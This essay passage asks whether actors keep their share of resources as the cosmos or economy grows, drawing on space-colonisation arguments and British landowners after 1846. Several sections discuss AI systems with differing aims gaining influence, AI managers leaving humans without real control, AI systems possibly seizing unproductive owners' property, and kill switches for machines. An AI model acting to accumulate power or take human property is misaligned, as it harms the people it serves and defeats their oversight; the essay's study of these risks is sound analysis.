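This is a problem for the common view that there is plenty of space for everyone. Bostrom's later book says the cosmos has plenty of resources for everyone, and *Superintelligence 25*, another part of the online discussion guide to that book, replies that this is true only if our values have little use for most of those resources. Each person may get less and less from extra wealth, but a community that values additional people could create more of them. If one star supports ten billion people comfortably, a thousand stars support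 ten trillion, and each of them may be as well off as the first ten billion. The value of stars to the community then grows in proportion to their number, even though their value to each member does not.

Aims can also change in importance as an actor gets richer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers people who have both selfish and altruistic preferences. Selfish wants are usually satisfied sooner, so people with even a weak wish to improve the world might spend almost everything on it once they became rich enough. A restrained actor content with its present holdings might find, after they grow a millionfold, that it cares mainly about aims that need as many resources as possible, and then regret having let its share fall.

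Forethought doubts that unlimited aims would always be altruistic. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival has. There is also little sign so far that great wealth makes people generous. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of that return.

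### When everything has an owner

An actor can get richer while its share falls only if the total is growing. If the total stops growing at *T* and all of it has owners, an actor with share *s* owns *sT*, so its share and its absolute holdings measure the same thing. It can then have more only if somebody else has less.

Once no unclaimed resources remain, a secure actor's share stops falling unless it sells or consumes what it has, because nobody can take its holdings or dilute its share by finding more. How much it owns from then on depends on how much it had already claimed.

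Unowned resources would run out sooner than a steady growth rate suggests. Bostrom notes that even if we colonised the universe in all directions at the speed of light, our resources would grow far more slowly than a population that kept doubling. If stars are spread evenly, the number within reach grows with the cube of the travel time, so the annual growth rate is three divided by the number of years travelled. After a thousand years of expansion, resources grow by 0.3% a year, and after a million years by 0.0003%. Inventions could make each star more useful, but presumably only up to some physical limit.

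Something like this has already happened with the orbit 36,000 kilometres above the equator. A satellite there stays over the same point on the ground, which is ideal for broadcasting, but satellites too close together interfere with each other's signals. At first, countries got positions by applying early. In 1976 Colombia, Kenya and several other equatorial countries complained that richer countries would fill the orbit before they could use it, and claimed the parts above their own territory. Other governments did not recognise the claim. The equatorial countries had lost no property and their economies were growing, but they could still miss out because the number of good positions was limited.

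Robin Hanson read Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as predicting that AI systems would make their human owners poorer by keeping too much of what the systems earned. Christiano replied, in remarks that appear in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, that people would probably become richer in absolute terms, much as Americans do when China grows, unless conflict followed. He still saw a problem, because "we care about our fraction of influence over the future" as well as short-term wealth.

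The essay is more tentative about why an actor should care about its share. It suggests that the share probably matters because it affects how much influence the actor has, since influence is zero-sum and resources are finite. That reason applies to an actor with unlimited aims and a long view. It gives no cause for worry to an actor that wants a comfortable few centuries, because total resources can grow faster than the actor's share falls during that time.

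### Trading with rivals that want something else

A small actor with unlimited aims may still do well if its rivals' aims are modest. Forethought imagines a society where most people hold common-sense moral views and a much smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its idea of a utopia and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority. Both groups would get a future close to the best they could imagine. The majority would value the other galaxies little, so the minority might be able to get them by offering little in return.

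Groups can also share resources. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might agree to create people who are both blissful and wise. But two groups that each want every galaxy for the worship of a different god have almost nothing to trade, even though their aims look similar to an outsider. Forethought thinks large gains from trade are especially unlikely when everyone is patient and has unlimited aims.

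Competition may tend to produce such rivals. People who do not discount the future save more, so they should own more in the long run. Forethought presents this mainly as a way for altruists to gain a larger share, but notes that patient people can equally be selfish or devoted to a misguided cause. If an actor loses share because others save more, those savers probably have plans for the wealth. They are less likely than Forethought's common-sense majority to sell distant galaxies cheaply.

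An actor that cares what others do with their own resources can also be blackmailed. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not, so she threatens to mistreat many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Security from force, theft and sabotage doesn't protect Bob, because Alice has not attacked anything he owns. The threat would not work if he cared only about his own farm.

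### Expanding first and spending later

So far we have assumed that an actor with aims other than growth will get fewer of the unclaimed resources. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term future, argued in 2012 that it might get nearly as many as anyone else. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman reasoned that the Eudaimonians could also expand at close to top speed until they reached the most distant galaxies within range, and only then begin spending on happy lives.

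His argument starts with what the Eudaimonians would have to carry. Both civilisations would send out probes that build more probes wherever they land. Each probe needs fuel, engines, factories, an AI system and perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The Eudaimonians' probes would also need instructions to create happy lives later, which might add a billionth to the data. Since data would be only a tiny part of the probe's mass and construction time, the extra instructions might slow the expansion by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would have travelled 9,999,999,999.99. They would arrive less than four days late, and chance differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

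The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away from us ever faster, so probes can reach only those within a few billion light years. Over that distance, a handicap of a trillionth is too small to decide the race. If the reachable universe were infinite, even that handicap would be too large, because over a trillion trillion light years the Locusts would get round the Eudaimonians and enclose them.

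We can use simple geometry to see how large a handicap can be before this argument fails. Suppose two civilisations start 10 light years apart, and one expands slightly slower in every direction. The slower one arrives first only at stars within a sphere that includes its home. The sphere's diameter is roughly 10 light years divided by the handicap, expressed as a fraction of the faster one's speed.

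| Handicap in speed | Diameter of the region where the slower civilisation arrives first |
|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 10 trillion light years |
| One part in a billion | 10 billion light years |
| One part in a million | 10 million light years |
| One part in a hundred | 1,000 light years |

The sphere in the first row is far larger than the region anyone can reach, so the slower civilisation gets almost half of everything, as Shulman concluded. The sphere in the last row contains perhaps two million stars, out of at least a billion billion. His conclusion therefore holds if the handicap is a thousand times larger than he guessed, but not if it is a million times larger.

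Starting late is more dangerous than travelling slowly. Suppose both civilisations travel at almost the speed of light, but one starts later. A five-year delay cuts its share of the distant stars from a half to a quarter, and a nine-year delay cuts it to 5%. After ten years, the other civilisation's probes have reached its home, and it gets nothing beyond that. Rival groups on a single planet have no such distance between them, so a delay of a few weeks might matter unless they had agreed how to divide the stars.

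Shulman's argument therefore helps an actor whose restraint applies to how it eventually uses its resources. The Eudaimonians don't give up any growth until the race is over. An actor that holds back now to test its technology or think longer about whether to expand cannot use the same plan.

The plan also requires the Eudaimonians to keep sight of their original purpose as they expand. In a reply to Shulman, Hanson agreed that a civilisation could keep a large fraction of the resources if it controlled much of the early frontier and was patient enough to compete as aggressively as the rest. But he said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. He also expected that probes could compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, so their aims would change far less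 than the aims of living things change through mutation.

Bostrom had accepted the point about copying errors eight years earlier, but thought it dealt with only part of the problem. An agent can also acquire new aims by growing up, learning, or adding new abilities to its mind. A society might have to ban experiment and reorganisation to prevent that entirely, and Bostrom considers such a static world undesirable in itself. Shulman's probes would have an easier task than a whole society, since they need only build and move on, but they would still have to solve unfamiliar problems for billions of years.

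Another worry is waste. Hanson had earlier described how a race to colonise space could burn up the "cosmic commons", with everyone using resources inefficiently to gain a little speed. A civilisation might dismantle whole solar systems for a one-in-ten-trillion chance of getting another probe to the frontier. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would match such spending as long as it increased the resources they could eventually use. They would stop as the universe filled up and there was less left to claim, and they would have no reason to burn the last stars they reached.

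### Copying a competitor's strategy

Christiano generalised this idea in 2019 as the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a mathematical argument about certain symmetrical games where an extra move never hurts. The second player cannot have a winning strategy in these games, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

Christiano considered AI systems whose aims differ from ours. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and such systems control 1%. People could split into 99 coalitions with 1% each, and every coalition could copy whatever the AI systems were doing to gain flexible influence, meaning resources or power that can later be used for whatever aims their holder then has. Together, the coalitions should then expect to end up with 99% of that influence.

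This reasoning depends on several conditions:

- The steps that gain influence are much the same whatever the influence is for. An actor that wants parks and an actor that wants factories both begin by acquiring land.
- The actor is as good as its rivals at finding and carrying out those steps. Christiano thought that people could not meet this condition unless they could get AI systems to work reliably on their behalf, since rival systems would otherwise have better thinking at their disposal.
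- The actor cares as much as its rivals about the long run. If it does not, it will spend more now and have less influence later.
- Large actors have no strategies that small ones cannot use.

The last condition makes strategy-stealing less useful to a shrinking minority than to a majority trying to keep its share. A majority with 99% of resources can split into 99 coalitions that each imitate a rival with 1%. An actor with 1% may be unable to imitate a rival with 99%, because it cannot control a chokepoint or build the only factory large enough to be efficient. If growth speeds up with size, as Forethought thinks plausible in an automated economy, a small actor will lose share even if it copies every decision its larger rival makes.

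Christiano and the writer Wei Dai disagreed about the condition that people care about the long run. Christiano suggested that people's impatience might give AI systems only a one-time advantage, after which the shares would be stable again. Wei Dai replied that we could lose much of the universe's potential value even if the loss happened only once. He also thought that people would make mistakes about their own interests, and that an AI system that deferred to them would repeat those mistakes. Christiano shared the worry that people might not understand or care about the long-term future.

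The problem is worse for a large group than for one person. Bostrom imagines a million people who would all like agents who enjoy life to exist in the distant future. Each knows that one person's savings would make almost no difference, so each spends the money elsewhere, and no such agents survive. They would all have preferred to contribute to a common fund. A restrained community may therefore lose share that its members wanted to keep because nobody organised the saving.

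### Rivals that value growth for its own sake

In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways. He first set aside races that everyone would like to stop. If two countries build huge arsenals out of fear, both would be better off with smaller ones, so they share an interest in an agreement. Such agreements may become easier as technology improves. He was more worried about cases in which good values are at a disadvantage and the other side does not want to stop.

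His main example is Shulman's Locusts, which want only to spread as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, a Locust might burn all of it to get to the next one 1% faster. Nobody can offer it a mutually beneficial slowdown, because any slowdown goes against what it wants. A hypothetical AI system that wants only paperclips, by contrast, needs resources to make them from, so it would agree with its rivals not to waste any. A Locust would also be a bad partner in arms control if it liked building weapons.

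By the earlier geometry, a 1% speed advantage would give Locusts nearly everything, but they may be unable to gain that advantage. Nothing can travel faster than light, and a probe already travelling at 99.9% of light speed needs more than three times as much energy to reach 99.99%, a gain of less than a tenth of a percent. The Eudaimonians could use that much energy too, since a few probes need very little of a galaxy's energy. Locusts get ahead only if using up resources on the scale of whole galaxies gives them a further advantage. Carlsmith says this depends on the physics of space colonisation, in which he is not an expert.

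Other handicaps can arise even against ordinary rivals. An actor may refuse to lie, steal or break promises when its competitors will do all three. The most competitive way to run a society might involve suffering or tyranny, which some actors would object to and others would not. Carlsmith points out that we have only about a century of evidence that liberal societies compete well, and that we have tried few of the possible alternatives. An actor may need to protect frail human bodies, while its rivals have nothing comparable to defend. It may use resources to keep its values stable, or take time to reflect while a rival goes ahead.

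Restrained actors have fairly exactly these handicaps, since by definition they will not copy every strategy that works. How much they lose depends on the restraint. A rule against breaking promises may even help an actor find partners, while a rule against building powerful AI could leave it with almost none of the unclaimed resources.

Carlsmith acknowledged a weakness in the example of the Locusts after a member of his audience pointed out that either side could be handicapped, since an agent with bad values might have scruples or weaknesses of its own. He agreed that he was choosing, out of all possible value systems, the one most likely to beat ours. It would be astonishing if no conceivable rival had an advantage. The important question is whether anyone actually creates such a rival, and Carlsmith sees some pressure toward that outcome. Agents that begin to value power and growth for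 their own sake may compete slightly better, so they may become more common even if nobody designs them that way.

He also questioned whether a universe of Locusts would be worthless. They would need spaceships, and probably great intelligence, to beat one another. If any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, that universe would contain a lot of consciousness. Their strategies might vary as much as species do in an ecosystem. So *v* in the earlier formula might be greater than zero. He still thought we should not simply allow unlimited competition, because it could plausibly be really bad.

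### How much might competition cost?

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80% likely that defence would have the advantage in space, because distances are so great that whoever reaches a star first can hold it with few resources. The commenter concluded that leaving Locusts entirely unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. A serious counterargument to the defensive advantage, which the commenter mentioned, is that the most efficient structures might be too large and slow to dodge an attack, so owners would have to choose between efficiency and safety.

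That estimate is of little use for judging secure holdings, because its 20% comes from the possibility that they are not secure. It includes no loss from Locusts when defence has the advantage. Yet a strong defence also protects whatever the Locusts claim first, so it can make an early lead permanent. The same commenter recognised this separately, saying that a rush to launch probes would put more reflective people at a disadvantage and could be another serious failure of strategy-stealing.

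The other danger on the commenter's list was vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space would collapse into a lower-energy state. The collapse would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The commenter thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that someone in our universe could cause it. If so, an actor with very few resources could destroy everybody else's resources, and no holdings would be secure in the sense we have assumed.

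### The price of controlling the race

If some values have a lasting competitive advantage, the usual remedy is to stop anyone from acting on them. Carlsmith says this might require bans on creating certain kinds of agent, and limits on space colonisation, reproduction, technological progress or military power. He finds these measures frightening and compares them to Cronus eating his children because a prophecy warned that they would overthrow him.

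People who propose such controls tend to picture their favourite version, but Carlsmith warns that they may get a different one. The controllers might become totalitarian, or might keep out newcomers, as a guild does, and let everything stagnate. They would need enough foresight to notice dangerous competition at every level, including within their own organisation, and to curb it without ending all growth and discovery. Carlsmith is unsure that anyone could do this, but concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of control, at least to restrain agents like the Locusts.

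Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion from a different argument. A single country that favoured enjoyable activities over production would fall behind countries that did not, so only an authority without outside competitors could protect such activities permanently. The authority could delay settling space until it knew how to keep the settlers within its laws. He accepts that creating such an authority might also increase the risk of a permanent, oppressive global regime.

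An actor with modest aims may have more to fear from this remedy than from the race. The family that wants only its house and its well loses little if strangers claim the stars, but it could lose a great deal to a world government with power over reproduction and technology. An actor that cares how the whole universe is used might reasonably accept that risk, so the two could want opposite policies even if they are equally restrained and equally secure.

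Owners can sometimes divide unclaimed resources in advance without controlling much else. In 1988, twelve years after the equatorial countries complained, members of the International Telecommunication Union agreed a plan that reserves at least one position in the satellite orbit for every country, however long it takes to build a satellite. Dividing distant galaxies would be much harder, because the parties would have to respect boundaries that nobody could police from Earth. A Locust would also sign only if it expected to get more from the agreement than from the race.

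## Landowners after industrialisation and human owners after AI

Nobody can check a prediction about distant galaxies, but history includes a few groups that kept their property while the economy around them grew much larger. British landowners between 1846 and 1914 are among the best documented. Lawrence Stone wrote in *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (London Review of Books) that they were the richest and most powerful aristocracy in Europe before their decline. Their share of the nation's wealth collapsed even though no army or mob took their land and Parliament did not break up their estates outside Ireland.

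The main figures come from *Agriculture, 1860–1914* (2008), a chapter in an economic history edited by Roderick Floud and Paul Johnson.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture's share of national capital | 60% (1832) | Under 10% (1912) |
| Agriculture's share of national income | About 20% (1851) | 6% (1900s) |
| Farm rents as a share of domestic income | About 7% (early 1850s) | 2% (by 1914) |

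Domestic income grew roughly three and a half times in money terms between the early 1850s and 1914, so 2% of it in 1914 was worth about as much as 7% in the early 1850s. Landowners as a group collected about the same total in farm rents as their grandfathers had. Rents rose until the late 1870s and then fell by about a quarter, which hurt families who had borrowed or made promises to relatives when rents were high.

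### The repeal of the Corn Laws

The Corn Laws taxed imported grain, which raised the price of British grain and therefore the rent farmers could pay. Robert Peel, the Conservative prime minister, relied on opposition votes to repeal them in 1846. According to *Critical Juncture Theory and the Repeal of the British Corn Laws*, only about a third of his party supported him, and his government fell that summer.

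Irwin and Chepeliev (2020), in *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel*, used a model of the British economy in 1841 to estimate the effects of removing a 28% tariff on grain. Landowners lost 3–5% of their income, while workers and owners of other capital gained about 1%. The richest tenth, who received nearly 90% of land rent, were about 1.4% worse off after allowing for cheaper food. The country as a whole gained almost nothing, because its extra imports raised the world price of grain and its extra exports lowered the price of textiles.

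This loss came through prices, but Parliament caused it, and it was smaller than either side had expected. Wheat stayed fairly expensive for another 25 years, partly because the Crimean War and the American Civil War interrupted foreign supplies.

### Cheap grain

In the 1870s, railways opened up the American prairies and steamships became much cheaper to run. The cost of carrying a ton of grain from Chicago to Liverpool fell from 67 shillings in 1873 to 24 in 1884. The price of wheat in Britain fell from 56 shillings a quarter (about 220 kilograms) in 1867–71 to just over 27 in 1894–98.

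*The Distributional Consequences of Trade* (Heblich, Redding and Zylberberg, 2021) traces the effects through about 11,000 parishes in England and Wales. People left the wheat-growing districts for the towns, and rural poverty increased. Between 1871 and 1901 the area of ploughed land fell by 29%, as farmers converted fields to pasture for cattle and sheep. Landlords had to lower rents or lose their tenants. An owner in Essex, where farms depended on wheat, lost far more than one who let dairy pasture in Lancashire.

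Many countries on the Continent responded with new tariffs, but Britain kept free trade. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservative government, in office when the slump began, needed the votes of urban working men, who were enjoying cheaper bread. Landowners still filled both houses of Parliament, but they could not get their tariff protection back.

Restoring the old 28% tariff would have made up roughly a quarter of the fall in the wheat price. It would have added at most 7.6 shillings to a price of about 27, and the price had fallen by almost 29. The rest of the fall came from foreign competition that a tariff of that size could not have kept out. A higher tariff, like those in France and Germany, would have recovered more.

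### Death duties and the House of Lords

In 1894 the Liberal chancellor William Harcourt introduced a tax on estates at death, with a top rate of 8% on those worth more than £1 million. The top rate reached 20% by 1914. If an estate passes to a new heir every thirty years, a tax of 8% at each death is equivalent to losing about 0.3% of it a year, and a tax of 20% to losing about 0.7%. Before the First World War, then, cheap grain did most landowners much more damage than death duties.

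Landowners' main political defence was the House of Lords, whose mostly hereditary members could veto bills passed by the elected House of Commons. In 1909 the Lords rejected a budget that raised death duties and taxed increases in the value of land. The Liberal government held on to power through two elections in 1910, then threatened to create hundreds of new peers who would vote its way. The veto gave landowners little protection once the government could change who belonged to the chamber. The Lords gave in by 131 votes to 114 and passed the Parliament Act 1911, which let them delay tax and spending bills by only a month and most other bills by about two years.

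The new land taxes raised hardly any money, and Parliament abolished them in 1920. But the top rate of death duty doubled to 40% in 1919 and reached 80% after the Second World War. At 40%, a family loses the equivalent of 1.7% of its estate a year. It is hard to say how much of this increase resulted from the Parliament Act, since both wars would have forced any government to raise more money, and the Lords customarily left budgets alone before 1909.

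Irish landlords lost much more through the law. From 1881 special courts set the rents on many Irish farms, cutting them by about a fifth in the first round. From 1903 the government lent tenants the money to buy their farms and paid landlords a bonus for selling. By 1914 most Irish farmers owned their land or were buying it. The landlords were paid, but they were too few and too unpopular to stop Parliament from changing their property rights.

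### Who stayed rich

Some of the landowners' losses came from arrangements they had made themselves. To keep their land together, many landowners put their estates under family settlements, which gave each heir the income for life but no right to sell. This tied the families' wealth to the price of farmland. The Settled Land Act of 1882 let heirs sell and invest the money elsewhere, but by then rents were already falling.

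Rothery's *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935* includes the example of the Strodes of Devon. In 1873 they had about 2,800 acres, which brought in £2,726 a year. Rothery values the farmland at 35 years' rent, or £95,410, so it was earning less than 3%. If they had sold it then and bought securities paying 4%, they would have received £3,816 a year and avoided the fall in rents. But they had reasons to keep the land, which gave a family standing in the county and authority over its tenants.

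The Strodes sold most of their land between 1910 and 1920, giving up their place at the head of a farming community. In January 1920 George Strode put £22,000 into eleven securities, including £15,000 in Australian state bonds.

Many others did something similar, often much earlier. Rothery traced the wealth that 250 landowners from three counties left at death between 1870 and 1935, and found that it held up well despite the farming slump. But the records mostly leave out land under family settlement. When a family sold such land, the proceeds could then appear in the records, so some families' wealth may have held up less well than the records suggest.

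The hereditary peers also stayed rich for longer than their rents would suggest. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, found that the wealth peers left at death began to decline only after the First World War and did not move with the price of farmland. The second finding is less surprising because their figures, too, omit settled land. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, drawing on the same research, reports that the average peer's wealth peaked at more than £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century and later fell to about £5 million. Other rich people's share of wealth also fell over the same period, so landownership alone does not explain the peers' decline.

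A few families did well without selling anything. Sir Richard Sutton, who died in 1918, owned 13,000 acres and several streets in Mayfair, and The Times put the income at £100,000 a year. Like the landowner in the two-good example, he had something that a growing number of rich people wanted and nobody could make more of. Even so, newcomers overtook landowners among British millionaires, where the landowners' share fell from 88% between 1809 and 1879 to 33% between 1880 and 1914.

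### Dilution without theft

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, uses the history of the landed aristocracy to dispute the common hope that owning the capital could keep humans in charge of an economy in which machines do the work. He argues that new kinds of capital would outgrow the old ones, so humans could own everything at the start, have nothing stolen, and still end up with a small fraction of the total.

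In his explanation, a landlord who has let wheat fields for decades can guess what a tenant will earn and set the rent to take nearly all of the surplus, but a factory's earnings are harder to guess. Suppose three builders each want a site. A site is worth 100 a year to one, 60 to another and 20 to the third, and the landlord cannot tell which builder is which. If the landlord must charge them all the same rent, 60 brings in the most. Two builders accept, the landlord collects 120, and the builder with the best idea keeps 40. That builder can buy a second factory with the profits and may never need the landlord's money.

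Millidge expects the same to happen with AI systems that can own property and trade for themselves. Human investors would understand new industries less well than the AI systems running them, so some of the gains would go to those systems, which would reinvest them.

Even if the original owners lose only a small fraction of their gains to newcomers, the losses add up, though how quickly depends on who receives the profits on the newcomers' own capital. If the original owners received 99% of all new wealth, including whatever the newcomers' factories produced, their share would never fall below 99%. It falls towards zero only if newcomers keep what they earn on their own capital. The table assumes that they do, that total wealth doubles ten times, and that the original owners lose a fixed fraction of the gains on their capital at each doubling.

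| Fraction of gains lost to newcomers | Original owners' final share | Original owners' final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 times as much |
| 10% | 60% | 613 times as much |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times as much |

Millidge thinks established owners today probably capture less than half of the new value, so the last row is closest to his view. His claim is about their relative share and the control that goes with it. He still expects humans who own capital and invest it well to become much richer in absolute terms, and his main argument assumes their property is safe.

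In Britain, farmland became less important to the economy much as Millidge describes, but its owners could sell it and buy other assets. Bond and Morton found that peers lost ground along with other rich people, which suggests that moving into new assets worked reasonably well for many of them. Millidge does not deny that diversifying helps, but he doubts that anyone can diversify completely when most growth is in firms that did not exist a few years earlier.

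The argument also assumes that the newcomers can own things, which AI systems currently cannot. A reader pointed out that if AI systems reliably served their owners, those owners would be like aristocrats who had entered the industrial revolution with a matching share of the industrialists working to enrich them. Dilution would then come only from other humans. Millidge proposes preventing the creation of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and pursue long-term aims without human control.

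### Equal returns and fixed shares

Rudolf Laine, who also writes about the economics of AI, worries about nearly the opposite outcome. Scott Alexander summarised his argument and replied to it in the Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. Laine supposes that AI takes over all work, including starting companies, so nobody can get rich through talent or effort any more. Everyone has an equally good AI adviser, so every fortune earns the same rate of return, and each person's share of total wealth stays what it was when AI took over.

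In Laine's best case, the world resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil. Everybody lives well, but people matter in the wider world only if their families had capital at the right time. Laine worries that relative shares among humans would never change, whereas Millidge worries that the human share as a whole would shrink.

Laine and Millidge could both be right, because Laine is discussing shares of human wealth and Millidge is discussing shares of human and AI wealth combined. If AI systems came to hold 90% of all wealth, a family with a thousandth of human wealth could keep that fraction while its share of the combined total fell to a ten-thousandth.

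Equal returns would not be enough to keep human shares fixed. Trammell and Patel's conditions for stable inequality also include equal saving and equal taxes, and Alexander's reply shows how much these could matter. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year and everyone received a basic income of $50,000, someone who invested half of it would have $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all would have only the next payment. People born later would start far behind anyone who had been saving from the start.

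Alexander thinks it fairly likely that governments would tax large fortunes until they grew more slowly than the economy. If the economy grew by 20% a year and capital earned 25%, a 40% tax on returns would leave investors with 15%. A fortune would still grow quickly, but its size relative to the economy would halve about every sixteen years. Inheritance could also divide fortunes in large families. If a couple had four children, and each of them had four, every grandchild would inherit a sixteenth.

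These replies all concern shares. Alexander also questions whether shares would matter, since people might be so rich that little was left to buy except old paintings and land on Earth. He also mentions that AI might kill everyone, in which case the only question that would matter is whether property is secure.

### Who can buy the fastest-growing assets

Laine's conclusion fails if some people can buy assets that others cannot. If the investments open to the public return 10% a year while total wealth grows by 15%, a family that reinvests everything would lose almost 60% of its share of total wealth in twenty years, however good its adviser. Nineteenth-century landowners had this problem too. They could buy railway shares, but most cotton mills and ironworks belonged to families or small partnerships that did not sell shares to strangers.

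Millidge argues against relying on index funds, which buy a little of every large listed company, because they hold today's established companies and miss most new ones until they are already large. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), an article from the research group Epoch AI, also considers the possibility that only large investors will be able to buy into private firms. A big public fund might then invest for people with small savings more cheaply than they could themselves.

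The public may not be able to buy shares in an AI company until years after its founding. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, when it was about five years old. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The shares rose 17% on the first day, bringing the company's value to about $1.75 trillion. The sale price therefore valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and the shares sold made up between 5% and 6% of the company.

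In March 2025 private investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. Its value had multiplied about 24 times before most people could buy a share, although each earlier investor gained less than that because the company had issued new shares along the way. Some of the gain reached the public indirectly, because Amazon and Google's parent company, which most index funds hold, had bought stakes years earlier.

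A family that owned an ordinary index fund throughout lost nothing in absolute terms and probably did well, but it lost some of its share of total wealth to Anthropic's founders, employees and private backers. People who kept their savings in cash or bonds fell further behind, and people with no savings could not have bought the shares at any point.

Picking the winners in advance is no safer. Alexander points out that IBM's shareholders did not capture most of the gains from computing, and Yahoo's did not capture most of those from the internet. He suggests owning shares instead of bonds, because a bond pays a fixed sum however much the economy grows. George Strode's Australian bonds protected him from the price of wheat, but they gave him no part in Australia's growth beyond the agreed interest.

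### Income from capital and control over it

Those bonds also gave Strode no say in how Australians used his money. Trammell and Ho think this difference between receiving income from capital and controlling it explains much of the disagreement about how to share the gains from AI. They arrange the main proposals by how much control each gives to ordinary people:

- With a universal basic income, the government sends everyone cash. Citizens influence the firms that produce the wealth only by voting for politicians who can tax and regulate them.
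- With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and pays out the dividends. It can vote as a shareholder, and it still receives its dividends if a firm moves abroad.
- With universal basic capital, each citizen owns shares directly and can vote them without going through the state.
- In an extreme version, each citizen also gets a device that can shut down or even destroy particular machines.

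Suppose one person receives $50,000 a year from the government and another receives $50,000 in dividends from shares worth $1 million. Their incomes buy the same things this year, but if the firms move to a country with no taxes, the first person's income may stop while the second person's continues. Trammell and Ho's distinction is thus mainly about the security of future income.

The case for control starts from the history of democracy. Workers in industrial cities could organise and strike, which gave elites a reason to share power and wealth with them. If robots do all the work, a strike achieves nothing, and a government might eventually stop paying people it does not need. A switch to turn off the robots would restore something like the power to strike. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that such a switch would also create obvious dangers, and they describe it mainly to show how far the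 idea of control could go.

They also give a reason to think income alone could be safe. Rich countries already support many people who do little paid work, especially the old. Each wealthy taxpayer pays partly because the others fund courts that would punish anyone who refused, and this arrangement could in principle last indefinitely. But it depends on everyone expecting it to continue, and a shock could change those expectations.

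People who wanted control could buy it with their basic income, so the state need not hand it out. Trammell and Ho list some reasons it might do so anyway. People used to living on wages might save too little, and widespread ownership might protect everyone from a few owners who controlled armies of drones. This protection would benefit an owner's neighbours as well as the owner, so individuals would tend to buy less control than would be good for society.

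Shares may also give less control than they seem to. Millidge notes that managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and that someone who owns a small part of each of five hundred companies has little reason to study any of them. AI managers who thought faster than their shareholders would widen this gap in knowledge. Humans might then lose control of the economy while still legally owning most of it. This could happen without any fall in the size of their holdings or their share of the economy, and an owner who only wanted the dividends might not notice.

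### Living as owners whom nobody needs

Humans who did no useful work would depend heavily on AI systems respecting their property. In *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems probably would respect it if they had property of their own. Unlike some earlier proposals for AI rights, his does not assume that AI systems would want to hire people. He thinks humans could live entirely on land, shares and other investments. Like Hanson's comparison with retirement, his argument is about the security of property, and it would hold even if humans came to own only a tiny share of all property.

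Assadi asks why the other 49 American states do not confiscate everything in Alaska, which is worth about $1 trillion. They have enough votes to change the constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because every other state would wonder whether it was next, and people would stop investing if their property could be taken. AI systems with wealth to protect would have the same reason to leave humans alone.

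His historical evidence is the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish most private property and trade after 1917. He reports that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. The country was also fighting a civil war, so we cannot blame confiscation for the whole collapse, but Lenin did restore some private trade in 1921.

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan objected that AI systems could distinguish owners who produce something from owners who do not. Taking property only from the unproductive owners need not frighten the productive ones. An attack on Alaskans, by contrast, would alarm other Americans, because Alaskans work and invest as they do.

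Assadi answered that today's useful AI systems will be obsolete one day. A system that expected newer models to replace it would not want a rule that let others take everything from the unproductive. Filan doubted that every AI system would have this fear, because engineers might keep upgrading a system in ways that do not work on a human brain. Assadi replied that if such upgrades were possible, humans might find ways to upgrade themselves too, for example by running as computer programs.

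The argument depends on many AI systems existing that cannot act as one. Nobody could threaten a single system stronger than everyone else combined. Assadi puts the chance of runaway improvement in AI software at 5–10%, and otherwise expects AI systems to join the human economy gradually and come to rely on its laws. He accepts that history includes near-total expropriation, as when British settlers destroyed Tasmanian society in the nineteenth century. He thinks this is most likely when a much stronger society suddenly meets a weaker one with no shared legal system.

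Other owners' fear that their property will be taken next protects less against partial losses than against full confiscation. British death duties applied to rich industrialists as well as landowners, so people with small estates didn't have to worry that the duties were the start of general confiscation. AI systems that would never seize all human property might still support taxes on idle land, or rules that favoured their own businesses over human ones.

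Critics of a similar proposal object more broadly that groups rarely keep political power after losing their economic weight, and cite the European aristocracy as an example. Britain's landowners did lose their power, but slowly. Farm rents were falling by the 1880s, but the Lords kept their veto until 1911. Adonis, in *Aristocracy, Agriculture and Liberalism*, notes that historians think the aristocracy played a significant political and social role until at least the First World War. The heaviest taxes on their estates came after the war.

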